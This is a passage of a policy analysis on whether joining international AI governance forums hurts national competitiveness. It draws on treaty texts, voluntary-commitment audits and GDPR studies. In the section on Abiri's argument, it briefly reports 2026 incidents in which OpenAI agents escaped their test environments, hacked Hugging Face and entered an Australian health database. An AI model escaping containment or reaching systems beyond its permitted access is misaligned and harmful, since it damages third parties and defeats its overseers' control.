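Two of these three men run companies with some of the most valuable secrets to protect, and they still asked for international standards. That is evidence against the fear that any disclosure gives away a competitive advantage. Vance's warning about dominant companies is a fair reply. A large company may accept some disclosure because the paperwork would hurt its smaller competitors more. Even then, the paperwork would harm competition inside the country, but not necessarily the country's position against its rivals.

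For now, the argument about secrets applies only to proposals, since neither the Global Dialogue nor the G7's Hiroshima Process can force a company to reveal anything. A government worried about secrets can attend both and tell its companies not to disclose their methods.

### Uncertainty

Investors in AI pay for data centres and research years before they know what rules will apply when they sell the results. Suppose an investor expects a 12% return, or 2% if a strict international regime arrives, and puts the chance of that regime at 10%. The expected return is 11%. If the country joins a forum and the investor raises that estimate to 15%, the expected return falls to 10.5%. An investor who needs 10.8% to go ahead would then cancel, even though no government has passed a law.

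In the example, joining is responsible only for the half point that comes from the change in the investor's estimate. The first full point would be there anyway, because other countries can write rules for their own markets whether or not this one joins. A critic would therefore have to prove that joining changes investors' estimates, and it may not change them at all if investors know that the forum cannot bind anyone.

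Uncertainty can also be a reason to agree on rules. Abiri contends that clear rules reduce uncertainty, while unclear liability paralyses companies. If so, a forum that settled on a common testing method might raise investment, while one that debated the method for ten years without agreeing might lower it. The worry about uncertainty is therefore more reasonable for forums that drag on than for those that reach a conclusion.

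### Cheating

Vance's remarks about authoritarian regimes point to the fear that a rival will sign an agreement and then ignore it. A binding AI treaty would face this problem, as arms control treaties do, but violations would be harder to detect because software is easier to hide than missiles.

A subtler version of this argument applies to soft law. A company in a democracy that breaks a public promise may face journalists, shareholders and lawsuits. A company in an authoritarian state may face none of these if the government approves of its conduct. The same voluntary text could therefore restrain one side far more than the other. This is probably the best argument against endorsing broad declarations, and it holds even if there is little drift.

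The risk that rivals will cheat gives a government little reason to stay away from meetings, since attending commits it to nothing a rival could exploit. Amodei's proposal for verification is meant to address cheating, but it would also increase disclosure, so a government worried about both cheating and protecting its secrets has to decide which matters more. The Trump administration has a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so it does not seem to think the risk of cheating rules out every agreement.

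### Abiri's reply

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at the Peking University School of Transnational Law, disputes the belief behind all five arguments, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice." He accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation could achieve it only if three assumptions were true.

One assumption behind the case against joining is that speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He argues that an advantage that disappears within months does not justify giving up lasting safety.

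The case against joining also depends on deregulation speeding up innovation. Abiri says the opposite is often true. Companies report that well-designed governance makes development smoother, he says, and investment flows toward regulated markets. He adds that environmental standards helped create Tesla and BYD and did not destroy the car industry. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental rules. It includes a 1995 article by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, which argued that good rules can prompt enough innovation to cover their own cost, and a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found generally small effects on competitiveness.

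Finally, the argument holds only if racing without safeguards makes a country safer overall. Abiri tests this over three periods, taken from Amodei's 2023 testimony to the US Senate. In the near term, deregulation removes the disclosure and liability rules that limit cyberattacks and mass disinformation. In the medium term, it weakens the checks that keep biological weapons out of the hands of small groups. In the long term, it pushes states to deploy systems more capable than people before anyone can control them. He thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. Since every country can reason the same way, the result is the "mutually assured deregulation" of his title, in which each country's racing makes all of them less safe.

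### Does the reply answer the worry about relative gains?

A government worries about relative gains when it cares less about how much it gains than about whether a rival gains more. Abiri's point about regulation and innovation would answer this worry completely if it were true of AI, since a country wouldn't lose its lead by adopting rules that don't hold back innovation. But his claim is about well-designed rules, and a country in a large forum does not control the design. The car example also may not apply to AI. Emission standards usually cover every car sold in a market, including imports, so they don't favour foreign manufacturers, whereas a rule that bound only a country's own AI developers would favour foreign ones. The flow of investment toward regulated markets doesn't prove much either, because those markets also tend to be rich.

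Abiri's point about short-lived leads answers only part of the worry. If capabilities spread within months, a country that falls behind can catch up just as quickly, so a temporary delay should do little lasting harm. But a 2% gap also leaves the leader almost no margin. A country three months ahead that accepts a four-month delay ends up a month behind. That month would matter a great deal if the country in front could use its AI to speed up its own research, and Abiri's benchmark figures cannot rule that out. The figures also don't measure advantages that change more slowly, such as computing power, where the United States has about five times China's share of the largest AI supercomputers.

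The argument about safety depends on who suffers the harm. Suppose a country that drops its safeguards alone gains 3 points of competitiveness and its rival loses 3. Its models do 1 point of damage at home and 4 points abroad. If both countries drop their safeguards, the gains cancel out, and each suffers 1 point of damage from its own models and 4 from its rival's. The table shows the result for one of the two countries.

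| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps safeguards | 0 | −7 |
| Country drops safeguards | +2 | −5 |

With these invented numbers, dropping safeguards is 2 points better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore drop them and end up at −5, although both could have had 0. This is Abiri's trap, and pointing it out does not help either country escape it, because a government that restrained its companies alone would end up at −7. Abiri concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play", but in this example a country that refuses to play while its rival continues gets the lowest score.

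His conclusion does hold if the damage at home is greater than the ground gained. If the home damage rises from 1 point to 4, a country that drops its safeguards gets −1 if its rival keeps them and −8 if its rival drops them too. Keeping them gets 0 and −7, so even a purely selfish country does better by keeping its safeguards. Events in 2026 showed damage both at home and abroad. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, another American company, as the Center on International Cooperation recounts. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health statistics database.

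Abiri has a good answer to Vance if most of the damage falls at home, and a country should then want safeguards whether or not it joins any forum. If most of the damage falls abroad, a country that cares about its relative position will keep its safeguards only if its rival does too. That would require an agreement whose terms both sides could check, which is close to what Amodei asked the Security Council to arrange.

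## Do forum agreements bind companies, or turn into laws that do?

The drift argument holds only if forum texts become rules that companies have to obey. No AI forum can impose such rules itself, so a text affects companies only if a government writes it into law or if companies promise to follow it and do. Both have happened, but in the best-documented cases lawmakers had already decided to regulate and took only wording or technical detail from the forum.

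### What a government owes under each text

The OECD can make binding rules but did not do so for AI. It describes its Decisions as binding on every member that does not abstain, and its Recommendations, which include the AI Principles, as political commitments. According to *The Legal Effects of the OECD Commentary as a Non Binding Recommendation* (2010), a tax study, Decisions are rare and bind a member only after it has completed its own constitutional procedures. A Recommendation obliges members to examine whether the proposed measures are appropriate. A government could meet that duty by studying the AI Principles and concluding that its existing laws are good enough.

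The OECD checks on adherents mainly by writing reports, and it cannot fine a country that has done nothing to carry out the Recommendation. One report, OECD (2024), assessed how adherents had carried out the Recommendation and whether it was still relevant.

Summit declarations are even weaker, since the summits have no permanent body to check what governments do afterwards. The G7's code of conduct is voluntary for companies. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, but it affects companies only through the steps each state then takes at home.

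| Text | What a government owes | What a company owes | If a government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Its best efforts, or at least a serious look at the proposals | Nothing | A critical report |
| Summit declaration | Political support | Nothing | Criticism |
| G7 code of conduct | Encouragement to its developers | Nothing, unless it chooses to take part | Criticism |
| Council of Europe treaty, once in force | Measures that carry out the treaty, and regular reports on them | Whatever that country's own measures require | Questions from the other parties, then negotiation |

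### How the OECD's definition of AI entered EU law

The clearest case of a forum text entering a statute is the definition of an AI system in Article 3 of the EU AI Act, which EU lawmakers modelled on the OECD's. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal had defined AI by a list of programming techniques, including some statistical methods that ordinary software had used for decades. Lawmakers later replaced the list with the OECD-based definition. Both texts cover a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

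The EU would still have had an AI Act without the OECD text, though Article 3 would have defined an AI system differently. The parts that would cost companies money, the bans on some uses of AI and the long list of duties for high-risk systems, were already in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

The borrowed wording may even have helped companies selling simple programs that only follow rules written by people. The definition leaves such programs out of the law, while the Commission's original list was more likely to cover them.

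The same definition has also ended up in very different legal texts. Marcu (2024), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, finds that the treaty's definition aligns with those in the EU Act, President Biden's executive order on AI and Colorado's AI law. The order did not outlast Biden's presidency. A shared definition makes it easier for a company to work out whether several countries' rules cover its product, but not how strict those rules are.

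### From the Seoul promises to the EU's code

The Seoul summit is a better example for critics of forums. At the summit, in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks of their models. They said they would define intolerable levels of risk, and would not release a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. In July 2025 the EU published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers of the most capable models to adopt a similar safety and security framework. Velasco and colleagues, writing while the Code was still in draft, say it built on commitments from the summits.

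A company that signs the Code can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to its models, so it has to show compliance in some other way. In 14 months, a promise that companies could ignore had become the standard way to comply with a binding law.

However, the legal duties came before the Seoul summit, so the summit could not have caused them. The European Parliament adopted the AI Act in March 2024, two months earlier, and the Act already required developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It also provided for a code that would explain how to meet these duties.

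The Seoul summit probably influenced the Code's substance as well as its wording, though it fell well short of creating the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks of this type in 2023, so the EU's drafters could have copied them without the summit. But the summit got over a dozen companies to accept a practice that only a few had followed, which made it easier for the drafters to treat it as normal for the industry.

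Companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made promises at Seoul, and the EU turned them into part of its legal system. As with other European rules, the requirements would have applied to American companies selling in the EU even if the United States had boycotted the summit.

Researchers disagree about how far such rules spread beyond Europe. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe two views. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for European customers, which costs little compared with building the model. The other is that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost too much and signatories will follow the Code worldwide. If the second view is right, a country's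 companies may end up following a hardened forum text that their own government never endorsed.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has taken AI principles furthest toward binding international law. It began studying a possible treaty in 2019 and adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) in May 2024. The convention opened for signature that September.

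The Council of Europe's AI convention draws on agreements made in the forums. Its drafters took into account the OECD Principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the G7's code of conduct, according to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). They copied the OECD's definition of an AI system, partly to help make different countries' rules compatible. They also named the Bletchley Declaration as an inspiration, although it was only six months old when they finished.

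This counts as hardening, but whether it should worry companies depends on what the treaty requires.

#### A choice about private companies

Parties must apply the treaty to AI used by public authorities and by companies acting on their behalf. That means they must protect human rights, provide oversight, and let people challenge important decisions that affect them. Parties must also address the risks from other private companies' AI, but they can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures."

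According to the explanatory report, a party that takes this second option does not necessarily need new legislation and may rely on administrative or voluntary measures. It may also keep its existing laws, because the treaty's wording is to "adopt or maintain" measures. A government with decent privacy and discrimination laws might therefore ratify the treaty and place few or no new duties on its companies.

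The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that by late October 2026, only three parties or signatories had declared what they would do about private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. All three can change their declarations at any time.

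This freedom to choose was a defeat for those who wanted a stronger treaty, including PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, which had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova attributes the treaty's handling of public and private users of AI to the setting in which states negotiated it. Governments used the talks to preserve their freedom to choose rather than to move toward firmer rules.

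The treaty's exemptions matter at least as much for competitiveness. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory training an unreleased frontier model would mostly fall outside the treaty.

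#### Ratification, and what it changed

The EU became the first party to ratify the treaty on 15 May 2026, according to Council of Europe (2026). This changed very little for companies in the EU because, under the proposed decision on EU Monitor, the EU would implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law. Forum agreements usually come before the binding laws, but in this case the European Parliament adopted the Act two months before the Council of Europe adopted the treaty, and the treaty's drafters could refer to the Act.

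The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts toward the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. At least four more ratifications are needed. Even if all four arrived in mid-December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027, almost eight years after work on it began.

Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). They are the EU, 15 Council of Europe member states and five other countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. A government that signs shows interest in joining the treaty but does not yet have to carry out its obligations.

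Taking part in years of negotiations did not oblige governments to sign the treaty. Eleven non-European states joined the negotiations, but six of them, Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru, had still not signed more than two years after the treaty opened for signature. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye had not signed either, although all four belong to the organisation that wrote it. Some of these governments may still sign.

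#### Could the treaty become stricter?

The treaty's own documents give the drift argument some support. The preamble anticipates further instruments on specific issues, and the explanatory report is more direct. If a party decides not to apply the obligations to companies, the drafters expect its approach "to develop over time" as it regulates the private sector. Each party must also report on what it has done, first within two years of joining and then periodically, which gives other governments and campaigners a regular chance to ask for more.

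However, any party can block a stricter version, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. A party can also leave by sending a notice, which takes effect after three to four months. These protections are much better than those in the UN General Assembly.

The pressure to go further would therefore be political. It would probably be weak in a large country with its own AI industry, and stronger in a small one that wants good relations with the EU. The treaty has not yet entered into force, so nobody can measure this pressure yet.

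### Countries that endorsed the same texts and regulated lightly

If endorsing forum texts led governments to regulate, countries that endorsed the same texts should have similar laws. Japan, Singapore and India are useful to compare with the EU because all three were founding members of the Partnership and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

- Japan has been one of the most active participants anywhere. It launched the Hiroshima Process as chair of the G7 and signed the Framework Convention in February 2025. Its AI law of May 2025 mainly promotes research and use. Companies have to cooperate with government policy, but the law contains no fines for those that do not.
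- Singapore relies mostly on voluntary frameworks and testing tools for AI in general. It has passed narrow laws on particular harms, such as a ban on deepfakes of election candidates.
- India published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that relied on existing laws and saw no need for a separate AI act at that stage. Three months later it hosted the AI summit in New Delhi.

Like the United States, these countries have been active in forums without regulating heavily. But they are well-known examples of light regulation, so they are not evidence of how common this is. South Korea, by contrast, hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024 and passed a binding AI law that December, although its parliament had already been considering AI bills for years.

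Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of frontier models but matter as markets or rule-makers. They read the primary legal texts provision by provision and recorded rules in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Where a jurisdiction had no rule, they recorded that as a finding too. Their figures are as of 30 July 2026.

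Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas, so on paper many governments share the same concerns. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in texts such as guidance and strategies. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues conclude that countries now regulate in similar forms, but that the legal force of their rules still differs.

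Very little of this binding law applies to the companies that build the models. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions requires model developers to carry out evaluations. Most duties fall on companies that use or sell AI systems, often because a regulator already supervised them for other reasons. Almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate models have the power to act on their findings.

The mapping is good evidence that forum agreements do not automatically become binding law. The jurisdictions it covers include regular participants in the summits, the Hiroshima Process and the treaty talks, and most of their provisions are still non-binding. It cannot show whether forums caused the 22% that are binding, because Schwab and colleagues did not compare participants with similar countries that stayed out. Counting provisions also gives a minor reporting duty the same weight as a heavy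 one. Some binding laws may still be on the way, since governments had begun to write rules for general-purpose AI only a few years earlier.

Kenya and Nigeria make it even harder to credit the treaty with strict laws. According to Schwab and colleagues, they are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers of any country in the sample, yet no African state took part in negotiating the Framework Convention. Both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but so did Japan, Singapore and India, which have light rules, so domestic politics probably explains more of the difference than the declaration does.

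### What climate policy suggests about peer pressure

Governments have compared climate policies in international meetings for much longer than AI policies. Research on the G20 found that peer pressure made members more alike in how many climate policies they adopted, but not in how strict those policies were. A government that wants to look cooperative can pass another policy fairly easily, but it faces much more opposition at home if that policy closes factories or raises fuel prices.

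The mapping of the twenty jurisdictions found a similar pattern for AI. Suppose two countries both adopt policies on risk assessment, evaluation and incident reporting, the first as laws with large fines and the second as published advice. A count of policies would give both countries a score of three, although only companies in the first have to change anything. A study that uses the number of AI policies to estimate the cost of joining forums could therefore exaggerate that cost.

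Peer pressure to adopt strict rules should be even weaker for AI than for climate. Countries can measure and compare their emissions, but AI risk has no agreed unit, so governments have a harder time shaming one another for weak AI rules. However, AI rules can spread through a market in a way that most climate policies cannot, because a handful of companies sell nearly the same model almost everywhere. One strict rule in a large market could affect all of them without any peer pressure between governments.

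A disaster caused by an AI system could also change things quickly. The climate finding is about peer pressure in ordinary times, so it is little help in predicting what governments would do after a disaster.

### Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

Voluntary promises cost companies money only if the companies keep them. The most detailed evidence on whether they do comes from commitments that companies made to the White House, not to an international forum. These commitments are similar enough to the Seoul commitments and the G7 code to be informative. Under all three, developers are expected to test models, protect them from theft and publish information about risks, but face no penalty if they don't.

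In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that made the commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company used outside experts to look for dangerous flaws. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got one point for each indicator where it had published enough evidence that it was doing what it promised.

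| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |
| Companies scoring zero for protecting model weights | 11 of 16 |

Model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the system. The low score for protecting them is striking because a government worried about rivals should fear such theft.

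The 53% is best read as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm, not the share that the companies kept. The companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, so they could have kept the others without saying so. This matters most for security, where publishing the details might help a thief. Some commitments also suited their signatories badly, because several of the companies develop few models themselves and had little to protect.

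The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Each scored at least 60%, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. These companies might have done most of this work anyway, since they have large safety teams and customers who ask about risks. Wang and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from public information what companies changed because of their promises. The commitments could therefore have cost even a high-scoring company almost nothing.

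The wording also allowed companies to do very little. The first seven companies' commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a company that never built such a model had no specific work to do. For the September group, the White House changed this to models more powerful than each company's own current best. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, tailored to each type of company, and backed by a requirement for evidence that the public can check.

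The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process is meant to fix the last of these problems. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations, which is respectable for a voluntary scheme in its first year but tiny compared with the number of companies that develop AI. The organisations describe their own practices, and nobody audits the answers. So far the framework shows which companies are willing to explain their practices, but gives little indication of whether taking part changes what they do.

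A company's voluntary promise can have legal consequences. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public statement to consumers as a deceptive practice, so a company that advertises a safety measure it does not use may be breaking the law. Large customers may also write the promises into their contracts. Both routes make voluntary promises binding without a new statute, whether or not the company's government attends a forum.

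By these scores, American companies documented only about half of what they had promised their own government. Soft law may therefore bind them less tightly than people assume when they fear that honest companies will keep voluntary promises while rivals cheat. But the study covered no Chinese companies, so it can't show which side keeps its promises more often.

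## What have data protection law and other earlier rules done to investment and innovation?

The worst outcome that critics of forums fear is a binding law with fines, which costs companies more than any declaration. The harm done by earlier laws is therefore a rough upper limit on the harm that joining a forum could do, as long as an AI law would be no harsher. Economists have closely studied one of these laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations collect, use and store personal data. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Fines can reach 4% of a company's annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, and the law also covers foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

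### How a rule can slow companies

The most obvious burden is the cost of compliance. Under the GDPR, companies must keep records of how they process data, report breaches, and correct or delete personal data on request. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites survey estimates of compliance costs that range from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones.

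Much of this cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. The large businesses in those surveys paid about 40 times as much as the small ones, but a large company can easily have 1,000 times the revenue. If the small company takes in $20 million a year and the large one $20 billion, compliance costs the small company 8.5% of its revenue and the large one 0.35%. Vance was referring to this effect in Paris when he warned that safety rules may protect dominant companies.

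Rules can also delay a product. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, note that Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the EU on 13 July 2023, almost four months after it did so in the United States and Britain. If a better model replaces each one after a year, a four-month delay cuts the time a company has to sell it by a third.

A vague rule creates uncertainty on top of these costs. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain that startups in 2018 often could not tell whether they needed users' consent or could rely on their "legitimate interest" in the data, because no court had settled the question. Many also depended on the compliance plans of large platforms such as Google and Facebook, which announced them only around when the law took effect and sometimes changed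 them later. Investors had to judge all this before putting money in, which was probably harder for those in California than for those in Berlin.

### Venture investment after the GDPR

In a revision of the 2025 study, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) changed the design to a triple-difference, which adds a second comparison to the difference-in-differences method. They compared investment deals from 2014 to 2019 in industries that rely heavily on data with deals in industries that don't, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. The extra comparison removes the effects of anything that affected all European startups at once, such as a weak economy.

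An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Each cell gives the number of deals before and after the law.

| | Data-heavy industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 100 → 90 | 100 → 105 | −15 |
| United States | 100 → 120 | 100 → 110 | +10 |

In Europe, the change in the number of deals was 15 lower in data-heavy industries than in other industries, while in the United States it was 10 higher. The difference between these two gaps gives an estimated loss of 25 deals, although the number of deals in Europe's data-heavy industries fell by only 10.

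Jin and colleagues estimate that the GDPR led to a 19.2% relative decline in financing rounds that included American investors but no EU investors, in exposed European industries. The figure excludes rounds in which Americans invested alongside Europeans and rounds with only European money. It also measures the number of rounds rather than the dollars invested, and because the decline is relative, the actual number of such rounds may have fallen by less. It would therefore be wrong to say that the GDPR cut American investment in Europe by a fifth, and even less accurate to say that it cut European venture investment by a fifth.

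The change may still have hurt these startups. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to invest alone, and the lead investor usually examines a company most closely before others commit. Foreign investors often bring advice and contacts as well as money. But Jin and colleagues did not measure whether the startups raised the money elsewhere or produced fewer inventions.

The earlier version, by Jia and colleagues, compared all EU startups with all American ones. Relative to the United States, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% and the amount invested by 13.15%. Deals led by EU investors fell by 12.98%, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Both versions report a figure near 20%, but the figures cover different deals, so one does not confirm the other.

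NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the earlier version, estimates the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and adds that the pullback eased over time. Over the past decade, venture investment has averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU, or roughly $32 billion a year in an economy of $16 trillion, and 0.7% in the United States. The loss equals about 5% of the EU's annual venture investment. Matching the American share of GDP would bring the EU another $80 billion a year, 50 times the estimated loss. American investors' reaction to the GDPR therefore explains very little of Europe's venture capital gap, which predates the law.

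American venture capital boomed in these years for reasons unrelated to the GDPR, so part of any European decline relative to the United States may reflect that boom, however much data a study uses. Groups made up only of EU investors also did fewer deals in American startups after the GDPR, which is hard to attribute to a European privacy law. The same caution applies to an earlier paper, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, which found that, relative to the United States, the number of EU deals, their average size and the total raised all fell. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*, the published version also compared the EU with the rest of the world and still found a fall in the number of deals, so the American boom cannot be the whole explanation.

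Jia and colleagues found no significant change in transatlantic investment when the EU passed the GDPR in 2016, although investors already knew that a strict law with large fines would take effect in two years. The decline came when enforcement began. If passing a law did not scare off investors, joining a discussion forum before any law exists probably wouldn't either.

### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

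*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left around the time the GDPR took effect. Within about nine months, a third of all apps had gone. The number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The apps that left accounted for only about 3% of usage, so few people missed them. The fall in new apps matters more, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations dropped by 43.7%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, and that the law discouraged some apps that would have become popular. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from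 apps.

These results lack a good comparison group, as Janßen and colleagues acknowledge. In the year after the GDPR, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the average ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Since these rates are similar, either the GDPR drove out apps worldwide or something else caused the exits.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google's removal of outdated apps, rather than the GDPR, explains most of the decline in Play Store apps in 2018. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it began its first large purge of outdated apps in 2018. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its App Store saw no similar drop.

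The Oxford reply is convincing about the apps that left Google Play. Janßen and colleagues found that apps asking for sensitive data were about twice as likely to leave in the first quarter. That could be an effect of the GDPR, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

It is less convincing about new apps. The number of new apps also fell by half in Apple's store, which Google's purge could not have affected. But the decline began in the second half of 2017, so a maturing market may have contributed to it along with the law.

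Developers' own reports suggest a real but smaller effect. In a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019, one in seven had removed an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had gone out of business, so the true shares may be higher.

For a country's competitiveness, the similar exit rates of European and foreign apps matter more than the total number of exits. Even if the GDPR, rather than Google's purge, caused the exits, it pushed out foreign apps about as often as European ones. European developers therefore did not clearly lose ground to foreign rivals in the Play Store, although European consumers may have lost useful apps.

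### What the GDPR did to production costs

Demirer and colleagues measured the GDPR's effects on companies' data storage and computing, using a large cloud-computing provider's records from 2015 to 2021. They compared companies operating only in the EU with similar American companies in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than the American ones.

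To calculate the financial cost, they modelled how companies combine data with computing. They estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22% on average. But companies spend far more on computing than on storing data, and even more on wages and equipment, so total production costs rose by less than 1%.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
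| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Across the industries studied, this added up to about €18 billion a year. Larger companies saw smaller increases in the cost of data, which fits the argument about fixed costs. The estimates cover only running costs, so they leave out any harm to innovation and the benefits of privacy. They also leave out multinationals, which include most of the companies that build leading AI models.

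These small cost increases are compatible with the fall in American investment. An established software company could absorb an extra 0.6%. A new company whose whole product depended on personal data faced a much larger risk, and even a small difference could be enough for an investor to choose a similar company in Boston instead.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Service resumed on 28 April, after OpenAI added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, had feared that if service did not resume, "Italy will have a gap compared to all other European countries". Few people expected the ban, and it applied only in Italy, so researchers could compare Italians with their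 neighbours.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) is the source of a widely repeated claim that Italian programmers' output fell by half. It studied programmers who listed an employer or other organisation on GitHub, a site for sharing code. For two working days, their chance of publishing a new software release on a given day was about 1.2%, down from about 2.4%. Their other activity showed no clear change, and releases soon recovered.

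A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed over 36,000 GitHub users for four working days before the ban and four after it. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, though they resolved slightly fewer routine problems. Less experienced developers became more productive, perhaps because they no longer lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes.

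Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Beyond Code*, which covered a longer period, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. They compared Italian developers with French and Portuguese ones, 88,022 people in all. Losing ChatGPT reduced output by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices' output fell the most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

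The longer study is probably the better guide, because software projects take weeks and a few days before Easter are a poor sample. Even so, the loss was modest given that the ban was much harsher than most regulation. Developers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, and many could get around the block with a virtual private network. A similar ban would do more harm in 2026, because programmers now use AI for much more of their work.

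Share prices point to a larger effect on some companies. Bertomeu and colleagues studied Italian companies whose work ChatGPT could help with or replace. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, these companies' shares fell by about 9% relative to those of less exposed Italian companies and similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Small and young companies did worst. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change.

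The exposed companies' share prices did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had begun to worry about future rules. This is some evidence that uncertainty can outlast a restriction, but it is tentative because other news could have held the shares down. The paper they eventually published, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts, who made fewer and less accurate forecasts during the ban.

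### French companies that stop at 49 employees

Rules can also discourage companies from growing. In France, many labour rules apply only once a company has 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council with wider powers. A company with 45 employees might decide not to develop a better product if making it would require hiring enough people to reach 50 and take on all those duties at once.

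*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, 2023) uses administrative records on French companies to test how regulation affects innovation. The share of companies that innovate, measured by patents, drops sharply just below 50 employees. When foreign demand for their products rises, most companies innovate more, but those just below 50 employees respond much less.

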